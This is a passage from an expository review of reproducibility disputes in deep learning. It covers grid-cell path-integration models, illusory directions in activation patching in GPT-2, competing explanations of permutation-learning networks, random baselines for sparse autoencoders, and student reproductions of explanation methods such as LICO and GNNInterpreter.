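Sorscher and several colleagues replied to the critique in November 2022. This account of their reply comes from its opponents, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, who quote and dispute it in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). Sorscher and colleagues presented the critique as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning. They argued that the theory already accounted for the cases in which grid cells fail to appear, that the result was robust to the width of the target, and that even Gaussian targets could produce grid cells with the right settings. They released new code to demonstrate the last point.

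Schaeffer and colleagues ran the new code. It did produce a lattice from Gaussian targets, but the lattice was square. The network was also more complicated and randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. Switching off fewer units, lowering the learning rate or changing the training algorithm removed the lattice without making the network worse at tracking position. The reply covered target widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, while Schaeffer and colleagues had covered 8 to 20. The reply also used networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their test at the larger size and again found that the grid cells were sensitive to the width.

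They maintained that they objected to the earlier papers presenting grid cells as a consequence of path integration when the researchers had chosen a target that produces them. They said they had never objected to ordinary tuning. Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments in the *Neuron* paper support that objection. A simple network that receives no velocity input and does no path integration also develops hexagonal patterns when it has a centre-surround target and a non-negativity constraint.

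The *Neuron* paper describes centre-surround outputs as essential in a short statement on its first page, and its discussion lists them as one of two constraints the researchers added. The critics therefore seem to overstate their case on disclosure when they complain that the paper leaves this special target out of its highlights, summary and introduction. A careful reader could find the condition, though someone who read only the abstract would learn only that the networks had "simple biologically plausible constraints". Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the target is biologically plausible, pointing out that real place cells do not show the inhibitory surround.

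Other researchers have not agreed on what to conclude. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports an independent attempt to repeat a 2018 experiment, in which grid patterns appeared only with the original batch size of 10 and larger batches drastically reduced the number of grid cells. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) accepts that earlier models needed hand-crafted targets or an extra training objective, and proposes a different mechanism. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, still describes several of the disputed models as evidence that networks trained to path-integrate naturally generate a group of grid cells. But it gives path integration a more limited role than the early papers did. In its account, efficient coding of position is enough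 to produce hexagonal patterns, and path integration makes the patterns of different cells line up.

Both sides might accept a position close to that. Schaeffer and colleagues argue only that path integration is insufficient. In other work they obtained several groups of grid cells by training networks to track position and spread their internal codes efficiently, without using place cells as a training target.

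### When a failed robustness check counts

Both disputes began with a successful reproduction. Running the released code alone would have shown compression in the tanh network and hexagons in the network with the softmax target, giving the critics no reason to object. Their objections came from robustness checks, in which they kept the task but changed how they built or trained the network.

Almost any deep-learning result will fail if someone changes enough settings, so a failure means little by itself. A network with a badly chosen learning rate may learn nothing, and its lack of grid cells would not be evidence against the theory. But in these cases, the ReLU networks still classified new patterns well, and the networks with Gaussian targets still tracked position. So compression and grid cells were not necessary for the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

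The breadth of the claims mattered too. If Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had claimed only that binned information falls in small tanh networks, the ReLU result would have been an interesting extension of their work. Likewise, Sorscher and colleagues' theory gives a useful account of which targets favour hexagons, even if it does not show that path integration alone produces them. The critics could refute the broader claims with a different network because those claims were about trained networks in general. A claim about one language model would be harder to refute this way.

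The two checks also required very different amounts of work. A reviewer with the code could plausibly have replaced tanh with ReLU in a network of a few dozen units during a normal review period, but training 11,000 networks was too much to expect of any reviewer. The critics had to write that work up as an ordinary conference paper to get it published, which is one reason some researchers have since proposed a separate track for refutations. The original authors were in the best position to run a smaller version of the same test, since they already had working code and knew which settings they had tried.

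## Can the numbers reproduce while the explanation stays in dispute?

In the disputes over compression and grid cells, critics trained different networks and got different results. Researchers can also agree on almost every measurement of the same kind of network and still disagree about how it works. This has happened with activation patching in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and with small networks that learn to combine permutations. Sparse autoencoders raise a related problem, because their scores barely change when researchers make part of the experiment random.

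### How patching a single direction can mislead

In the landmark example, the researchers copied the whole output of an attention head from one run into another. Often they want to be more precise, because a network may represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. To patch one direction, they shift the activations along it until they match the other run, and leave everything else alone. If **a** and **b** are the activations in the source run and in the run being changed, and **v** is a direction of length one, the patched activations are

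**b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**) **v**

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds **v** by training. It adjusts the direction until patching it changes the model's output in the intended way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce a convincing effect in a part of the network that does nothing for the task. Two invented neurons are enough to see how. The first is 1 when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it is about the Colosseum, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second would push the model towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 for both landmarks. Patching from the Eiffel Tower run, (1, 0), into the Colosseum run, (−1, 0), gives:

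| What is patched | Activations afterwards | Push towards "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two runs differ by √2 along the diagonal, and moving that far along it adds 1 to each neuron. The second neuron therefore ends up at 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected direction to switch on the dormant one. Since DAS searches for a direction that changes the output, it would pick the diagonal.

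### The suspect direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", and it should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to attend to the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output.

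The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, a block of ordinary neurons, lies between these two sets of heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. A matrix turns its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, which then join the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are therefore disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, trying to make the model choose the wrong one. On average, the right name's logit is about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced this difference. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name had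 the higher logit on average after patching, and a negative figure means that the difference grew.

| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
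| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

On a typical sentence, a fall of 46.7% would cut the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. But patching the entire MLP, which includes this direction, slightly helped the model. The effect also mostly disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later layers. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test. Every part of the residual stream connects to some later component, so there they removed the part that has no influence on the queries of three of the name-copying heads.

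A random baseline strengthened their case. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in its activations, with an even larger effect. They had tested their directions on names and sentence templates not used to train DAS, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the result.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. They also proved that this kind of patching is closely linked to a popular method that edits facts with a small change to an MLP's weights. Other researchers had been puzzled that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A dormant pathway would explain this, because the edit can create a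 new route to the answer without changing the old one.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that calling something an illusion presupposes a true explanation, and that nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. They also consider a rival reading, in which the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other out. In the two-neuron example, patching along one diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, changes the output by 1 and patching along the other, (1, −1)/√2, changes it by −1, so patching both neurons leaves the output unchanged. They reject this reading mainly because, by their argument, almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain such a pair, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

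### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reran the name experiment and got nearly the same figures. Their residual-stream direction flipped 70% of predictions, and their MLP direction flipped 4%. They also agreed that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names. The group, which included the developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it.

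Wu, Geiger and colleagues took their main counterexample from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, which describes a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input *x*. The neurons take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Only the part of a direction that lies along (0, 2, 1), called the connected part, can affect the output. For the third neuron, that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu, Geiger and colleagues patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, patching the third neuron raised the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the connected part raised it to 1.8. Because the effect fell by 80%, the test would have classed the third neuron's direction as an illusion, even though both sides accept that this neuron carries the signal.

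The 80% depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length one gives about (0, 0.89, 0.45). The patched activations are then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost. Wu, Geiger and colleagues knew that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector, but they wrote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, whereas in this network it removes the illusion.

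Rescaling does not fix the test here, however. The direction that Makelov and colleagues built to be illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has the same connected part once rescaled, so it passes too. The test cannot distinguish a good direction from a bad one in a network with a single output number. The MLP in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the test can at least give different results for different directions there.

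Their broader argument, which does not depend on the toy network, is that a model's inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and those activations will usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore. A good representation can therefore have a large disconnected part. Wu, Geiger and colleagues accept that the effect will be common in MLPs, but regard it as a fact about the network's geometry that an interpretability method ought to find.

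They also criticised the evidence from GPT-2:

- Flipping 4.2% of predictions is a failure to find anything, in their view. Their own studies with DAS often reach much higher figures, around 85% in one case.
- The percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the difference falls by about 50% although the model's behaviour hardly changes.
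- In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might do no more than insert the other answer.

The last objection is strong and limits what the experiment on facts can show about DAS when researchers use it properly. The objection about percentages has less force for the names, where the model strongly favours the right answer at the start. Makelov and colleagues had also explained that a partial effect could matter because several components often contribute to one signal, and three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

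The remaining disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups think that the MLP contributes little to the task and that the residual-stream direction is real. They disagree about whether a direction that changes the output only when someone patches it is any evidence of how the model works. Another exact re-run would not settle this, because they already agree on what the result would be.

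### How much of the effect comes from the training objective?

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) made part of this argument measurable in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Patching the whole state at a location involves no training, so its effect must come from the network. They use this patch as the reference for any direction learned at the same location.

To a first approximation, the effect of patching a direction **d** is

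(**w**·**d**)(**d**·**Δ**)

where **Δ** is the difference between the activations in the two runs and **w** describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If researchers split the activations into perpendicular directions, the separate effects add up to **w**·**Δ**, the effect of patching everything. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back.

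In the two-neuron example, **w** is (0, 1) and **Δ** is (2, 0), so patching everything has no effect, while patching the best direction has an effect of 1. A single direction can also have a larger effect than patching everything when the network does use the location. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with **w** = (1, 1) and **Δ** = (1, 0). Patching everything and patching only the direction in which the activations change both have an effect of 1. But a direction halfway between **w** and **Δ** has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. A method that selects for large effects will choose the halfway direction, even though it represents the concept less exactly.

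They tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, patching everything has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with its usual training objective exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the effect of the learned directions differed from that target by a median of about 3%.

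They then compared learned directions (DAS) with whole-state patching at 18,221 places inside six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. These are the places that resemble the MLP in GPT-2. Most effects there were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but a few were large.

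Many of these effects work by changing where the model attends. In one example, the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review. Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 has 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the DAS direction has 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention patterns fixed, the DAS effect also fell to 9%.

The comparison also changes how to read some published scores. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts in language models, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes two sets of word positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting the order improved several other methods' scores, but DAS still scored highest. Because DAS's objective had selected for its lead over whole-state patching, the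 benchmark does not show that DAS locates concepts more accurately. In another published experiment, a direction for sentiment had scored 109.8% at a point where patching everything must score exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz's re-run gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so it is not clear that the direction scores higher than patching everything.

These results support Makelov and colleagues' warning that a strong effect from a learned direction is weak evidence that the network uses it. But they also complicate the original contrast, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole stream, so a larger effect than the full patch cannot be what makes a direction illusory. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison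 does not settle whether such effects are illusions or, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue, evidence of hidden structure in the network. It does show how much of a reported effect the network produces without help from the method.

### Two algorithms for combining permutations

The next dispute is about networks simpler than a language model, which might be too messy for anyone to agree on how it works. These networks have one hidden layer and learn a task that mathematicians understand completely. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement, or permutation, after another gives a permutation that is also among the 120. Together they form the group S₅. The network receives two permutations and has to name the result of combining them.

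Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network uses representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each permutation so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying matrices. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with each of the 120 possible answers. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is highest for the right answer. In the network they examined most closely, two representations explained the output well: the "standard" one, with four-by-four matrices, and the "sign", which is 1 for half the permutations and −1 for the rest.

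Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 1 to position 5. In their example, each of the neuron's two inputs contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its coset. The contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation sends object 1 to position 5. With enough such neurons, the network can determine where every object goes. Apart from the simple case of a permutation's sign, they found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication.

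The two accounts can predict almost the same output. For the standard representation, the trace for a candidate answer is the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer send to the same position, minus one. The number of cosets the two permutations share is the same count without the subtraction. Either way, the right answer matches on all five objects and a wrong one on at most three. Chughtai and colleagues had reported that the network's output follows the trace. Stander and colleagues found the same correlation but attributed it to coset counting, so repeating the measurement could not decide between the two explanations.

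They therefore looked for results that only one account would predict. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on the permutations of six objects, more than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets. In the S₅ networks, swapping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while swapping both signs left it at 100%, as expected if the networks rely on cancellation. Replacing the ReLU function with the absolute value, which should make each coset neuron a cleaner detector, reduced the networks' already tiny error. They argued that the matrix multiplication account would not predict this.

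### An attempt to decide between them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that defended DAS, proposed a stricter test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They reasoned that if we really understand a network, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in that version. It then calculates how far the real network's output could differ from the idealised one. Wherever the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must be right.

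They trained 100 networks on S₅ and applied the test to the coset explanation and to one of their own:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not given |
| Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it leaves out how the hidden layer would carry out the multiplication.

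Wu, Jaburi and colleagues combine the two explanations. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, but the representation acts by shuffling a small set of vectors. In the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Permutations that send one of these vectors to the same place give the same result for anything computed from it, which produces the cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that an input weight pattern has this structure exactly when it has both properties the earlier papers described. Each earlier paper had found something true about individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

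The combined account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than a close relative with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in a suitable set. The smallest such set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for its relative, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

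The average is 50.4% because the program guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the other half. In many of the failures, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could see that the network did not have the structure they had proposed. They claim to understand only about half of these networks, which were all trained on S₅. They discovered this gap in their understanding only because the proofs failed.

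The 0% guarantee for cosets is only weak evidence against the coset account. A high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a low one does not refute it, because turning an informal explanation into a program requires choices. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions about the coset account may have been needlessly pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. A failed intervention can refute an account, but the successful interventions here did not show which account was right.

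Later work has mostly built on the combined picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single representation in a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU and trains on every possible pair. The proof supports what Chughtai and colleagues saw in individual neurons, but it does not show that the network multiplies matrices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports approximate cosets in networks that learn clock-style arithmetic, which would extend the coset account to another family of groups.

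Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated before training which part of the input space a network should end up using. When they confined networks to that part from the start, the networks learned to combine unseen pairs of permutations after 150 training steps instead of 64,050. This is good evidence that the representations matter, since the prediction could have failed. But the result concerns the information a network keeps about its inputs, and both algorithms could use the same information.

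Their theory doesn't determine which of two representations of S₅ with four-by-four matrices a network will learn. These must be the standard representation and its product with the sign representation. The standard one needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100, which may explain why networks usually learn the standard one. Nobody can yet predict in general which representations a given network will learn. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because the choice varies with the random seed. A re-run with a new seed could therefore find different representations without contradicting the original explanation.

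### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP with random weights, which showed that a method can indicate structure where training has put none. Other researchers have run similar checks on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which people usually judge by whether their features have clear labels and whether those labels predict when the features will be active.

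Heap and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. An automated procedure for labelling features and scoring the labels gave results similar to those for trained transformers. This can happen because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one word, and the label for that feature will be correct. But the label only describes the text, so we can't use it to learn what the model was trained to do with that text.

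*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. The baselines fixed either the directions of the features or the pattern of their activity at random values. They scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
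| Sparse probing: predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing: changing the output through the features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Someone who reran a published SAE experiment might get 0.90 for interpretability again, which would show that the paper reported its result correctly. The score would still be poor evidence that the SAE had found the model's own concepts, because the baseline scored 0.87 without learning them. The margin over the baseline is what matters, and it is 0.03 on two of the three measures and slightly negative on the third.

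Heap and colleagues' result means that a high labelling score cannot show that a feature reflects something the model learned. The February result means that high scores on these three measures cannot show that training the SAE was worthwhile. Neither implies that every SAE feature is meaningless. A random direction in a trained model can still pick up real information. A trained SAE might also contain some features that no baseline would find, and an average over thousands of features would hide them. A paper that relies on one feature, such as one meant to detect deception, could answer the objection by showing that the feature does better than the best match from a random baseline.

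Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, has argued that interpretability is in no worse shape than other areas of AI. He may well be right, since machine learning papers often lack baselines or use metrics that make results look too good. But this is less reassuring for safety-relevant claims, because a developer who wants to rely on an SAE feature to decide whether a model is safe needs to know that the feature works regardless of how other fields are doing.

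## What have organised reproduction efforts found about explanation methods?

Since 2017, reproducibility challenges have recruited people, mostly students, to choose a paper and test its claims, usually as coursework. They have less at stake than the researchers who contested compression, grid cells and patched directions, who were all writing their own papers. Some participants have tested explanation methods, which are general tools for showing why a network gave a particular output. One common method, the saliency map, shades the parts of an image that most affected the output.

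### From a course project to a NeurIPS track

Joelle Pineau of McGill University launched the first challenge in October 2017, using papers then under review for ICLR 2018. Under the rules in McGill's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, participants tried to reproduce some or all of a submission's experiments, then posted a report on OpenReview as a contributed review, where they could discuss it with the authors. The organisers suggested a deadline of 15 December, ten weeks after the announcement, so that the reports could be considered in the acceptance decisions. For students in the machine-learning class that set McGill's *Project 4*, the public review was part of the assignment.

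The organisers told participants to use the authors' code when available. Participants short of computing power could choose to test only the simpler methods that a paper used for comparison, since researchers sometimes set these up carelessly. The organisers wanted to know which parts of a paper participants could reproduce and what resources this took, rather than whether the paper passed or failed. They also proposed that authors could make a participant who had improved the paper a co-author, which would reward good work but give the person checking the paper an interest in its success.

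Pineau and colleagues give the participation figures for the first three rounds:

| Challenge | Papers submitted to the conference | Papers claimed by participants | Reports reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 981 | 123 | Not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 1,591 | 90 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 6,743 | 173 | 84 |

In the second round, described in McGill University's *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge*, teams claimed papers on a public list to avoid duplicating each other's work. The third round began on 31 October 2019, just after the final versions of NeurIPS papers were due. Participants now had the final code and knew who the authors were, but a failed reproduction could no longer affect whether NeurIPS accepted the paper.

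By 2022 the organisers covered papers from many conferences and journals and let several teams work on the same paper. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) write in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* that they received 74 reports, down from 102 the year before, and published 45 in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications. Most participants were students.

According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began publishing through TMLR in 2023. It held its first standalone conference at Princeton University in August 2025 and is an official track at NeurIPS 2026 in Sydney, from 6 to 13 December. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study concern papers published in 2025 or later and that TMLR accept it first. The MLRC committee then checks mainly that the study fits the track.

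In 2017, students could get their reports to an area chair before the decision, but nobody had reviewed the reports. A study in the 2026 track has passed TMLR's full review, but it appears long after the decision on the paper it tests. The incentives have also changed. NeurIPS welcomes confirmations and failures equally, but says the most insightful submissions tested a paper's claims in new settings. A student who reproduces the published numbers exactly therefore has good reason to add an experiment.

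MLRC's *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* and the 2026 call sort studies by type, such as reproductions and meta-analyses, not by subfield. The amount of interpretability work in these two editions therefore depended on what volunteers chose, and nobody seems to have published a count.

Four earlier reports, all by teams at the University of Amsterdam, show in more detail what such studies can find. One of the university's courses had a curriculum built around the challenge.

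### LICO and the missing code

Lei and colleagues (2023) proposed LICO, a method for training image classifiers. It pushes the network's representation of an image towards a text encoder's representation of a prompt containing the image's label. Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) tested three claims about LICO: that it consistently improves saliency maps, that it consistently improves accuracy, and that it helps more when there are more categories. They were mostly unable to reproduce the original results.

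To score a saliency map, they blurred an image and restored its pixels in the map's order of importance. If the map is good, the probability of the right class rises quickly. They then removed pixels from the original image in the same order, which should make the probability fall quickly. The overall score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. The table shows it for ordinary training and then for LICO, with three ways of drawing the maps:

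| Images | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 9.9 / 1.7 | 25.8 / 28.2 | 41.5 / 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 6.5 / 4.2 | 26.2 / 23.6 | 40.9 / 39.9 |
| Imagenette (10 categories) | 23.3 / 21.0 | 54.1 / 49.0 | 34.7 / 34.5 |
| ImageNet, 20% of the data (1,000 categories) | 22.4 / 18.8 | 27.3 / 20.4 | Not tested |

LICO scored lower in nine of the eleven comparisons. This contradicts the claim of a consistent improvement, but it is weaker evidence that LICO makes the maps worse. In another experiment by the same team, the ordinary network's RISE score on CIFAR-10 was 35.7 instead of 41.5, a difference of 5.8, which is larger than nine of the eleven gaps in the table.

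LICO lowered accuracy on all four sets of images, by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and having more categories did not help. When Fletcher and colleagues trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell from 28.5% to 18.6% with LICO, although Lei and colleagues had reported that the method was especially useful with little data. Fletcher and colleagues suspect that Lei's team used a step it had not described.

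The repository had no code at first. Lei and colleagues uploaded some after the team emailed to point this out, but they never replied, though the team kept emailing for more than four weeks. The uploaded code lacked the training loop and one of the two loss functions that define the method. (A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce.) The other loss function did not match the paper, which described aligning parts of the image with individual words of the prompt. The code instead reduced each prompt to a single vector, which the team thought made the loss meaningless. The team tried this version and then wrote its own from the paper's description, but neither gave the published results.

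They also found a possible flaw in the method as described. The missing loss function compares two tables of similarities, one for the B images that the network processes together and one for their prompts. Each entry has the form

exp(−D/τ) / Σ exp(−D/τ)

where D is the distance between two items, and training is free to choose τ. As τ grows, every entry in both tables approaches 1/B. The tables then match and the loss falls to zero, even if the images and prompts are not aligned at all. But when the team fixed τ at 1, the results hardly changed, so this does not explain the failure.

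Fletcher and colleagues concluded only that nobody could reproduce LICO from the paper and the public code as they stood. They acknowledged that their version might differ substantially from the one that produced the published numbers. Their result therefore casts serious doubt on the published evidence for LICO, but much less on the idea behind it.

### GNNInterpreter and its random seeds

Graph neural networks process data made of nodes and links, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Wang and Shen's GNNInterpreter tries to show what such a network looks for in a whole class of graphs. It generates an artificial graph G that maximises

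(the network's score for the class) + μ × (similarity of G to the average real graph in the class)

where μ sets the weight of the second term. Wang and Shen added that term to keep the graphs realistic, so that users would not have to write down rules of chemistry, for example.

Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] Gnninterpreter*, used the public code with small fixes. The original paper does not link to this code, but they found it on the main author's GitHub page and checked that it closely matched the described method. They reached a separate verdict on each of four claims:

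| Original claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations are faithful and realistic without specialist knowledge | Rejected, except on one added dataset | Results varied with the random seed, training was unstable, and good settings required specialist knowledge |
| The method works with different kinds of nodes and links | Partly confirmed | It worked on datasets with different features |
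| Explanations represent the class better than those from XGNN, an earlier method | Rejected | They were generally about as good as XGNN's |
| Training is much faster than XGNN's | Confirmed | Users should add the time they spend on tuning or on trying seeds |

The first verdict is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the method. If the same network and class give a different explanation with each seed, users have no good way to choose one unless they already know what a good explanation looks like, in which case they can keep trying until it appears. The verdict also makes the fourth claim less valuable, because one fast run is not enough.

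The exception was a dataset of Reddit discussions that Vasilcoiu and colleagues added. Graphs in its two classes average 641 and 218 nodes, compared with about 18 in the original paper's dataset of molecules. They think the method works better on large graphs. Size may be the reason, but Reddit threads differ from molecules in many other ways, and one dataset is not enough to tell.

### Two reports on the same paper

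Most explanation methods measure how each part of an input affects one number, such as a classifier's score for "dog". A network trained without labels produces a whole list of numbers, f(x), and none of them stands for a category. In 2022 Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed reducing the list to one number by comparing the original input x with an altered version x̃:

g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which usually multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Existing methods can then measure how each pixel affects g.

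Two teams tested this work in the 2022 challenge: Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* and Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. Both ran the original code after fixing small bugs, such as a missing import. Repeating the original experiments took the first team 90 hours on a graphics processor and the second team 68. A reviewer with one such processor could have done the same in three or four days of computing.

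In the main test, the teams replaced the pixels that a method ranked as most important and measured how far the network's representation moved. The representation should move further than it does when random pixels are replaced. Both teams matched the published results for handwritten digits and heartbeat recordings. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, both got curves shaped differently from the published ones.

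The teams judged this discrepancy differently. Pariza and colleagues divided the claim into four parts and found that one, that the explanation methods beat random pixels, failed on CIFAR-10, so they called the claim partially reproducible. Langezaal and colleagues found that two of the methods still beat random pixels, as in the original, and decided that the claim held. The verdicts differ at least partly because Pariza and colleagues read the claim more strictly.

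The authors answered both teams' questions and suggested that the CIFAR-10 network might have had different weights from the original, but neither team tested this. If the authors are right, the published curve describes one training run, and finding the typical curve would take several runs.

Both teams also confirmed the claims about example importance, which identifies the training examples that best explain how a network represents a new input.

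The last claim that both teams tested concerns networks that compress an image into a few numbers. Researchers can encourage each number to track one property, such as size or position, a practice called disentanglement. Crabbé and van der Schaar had found that saliency maps for the individual numbers remain hard to interpret, and that stronger disentanglement does not make the maps more distinct. Both teams agreed, but the second team's plots looked quite different from the originals and had very wide margins of uncertainty. Crabbé and van der Schaar had described 20 runs for each setting, but their code performed five, as did the second team. The authors replied that these networks are extremely unstable.

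Noise can hide real improvements, so noisy data can easily seem to confirm a claim that something does not improve. The first team's additional experiment is more informative. When they added a training penalty that favours smooth saliency maps, the maps became more distinct as disentanglement increased. So Crabbé and van der Schaar's finding holds for the networks they trained but not for all networks of this type.

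### Does it help when authors reply?

The LICO authors did not answer questions and the reproduction failed, while the label-free authors did answer and most of their claims held up. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. He had tried to reimplement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%, and his figures imply the following breakdown:

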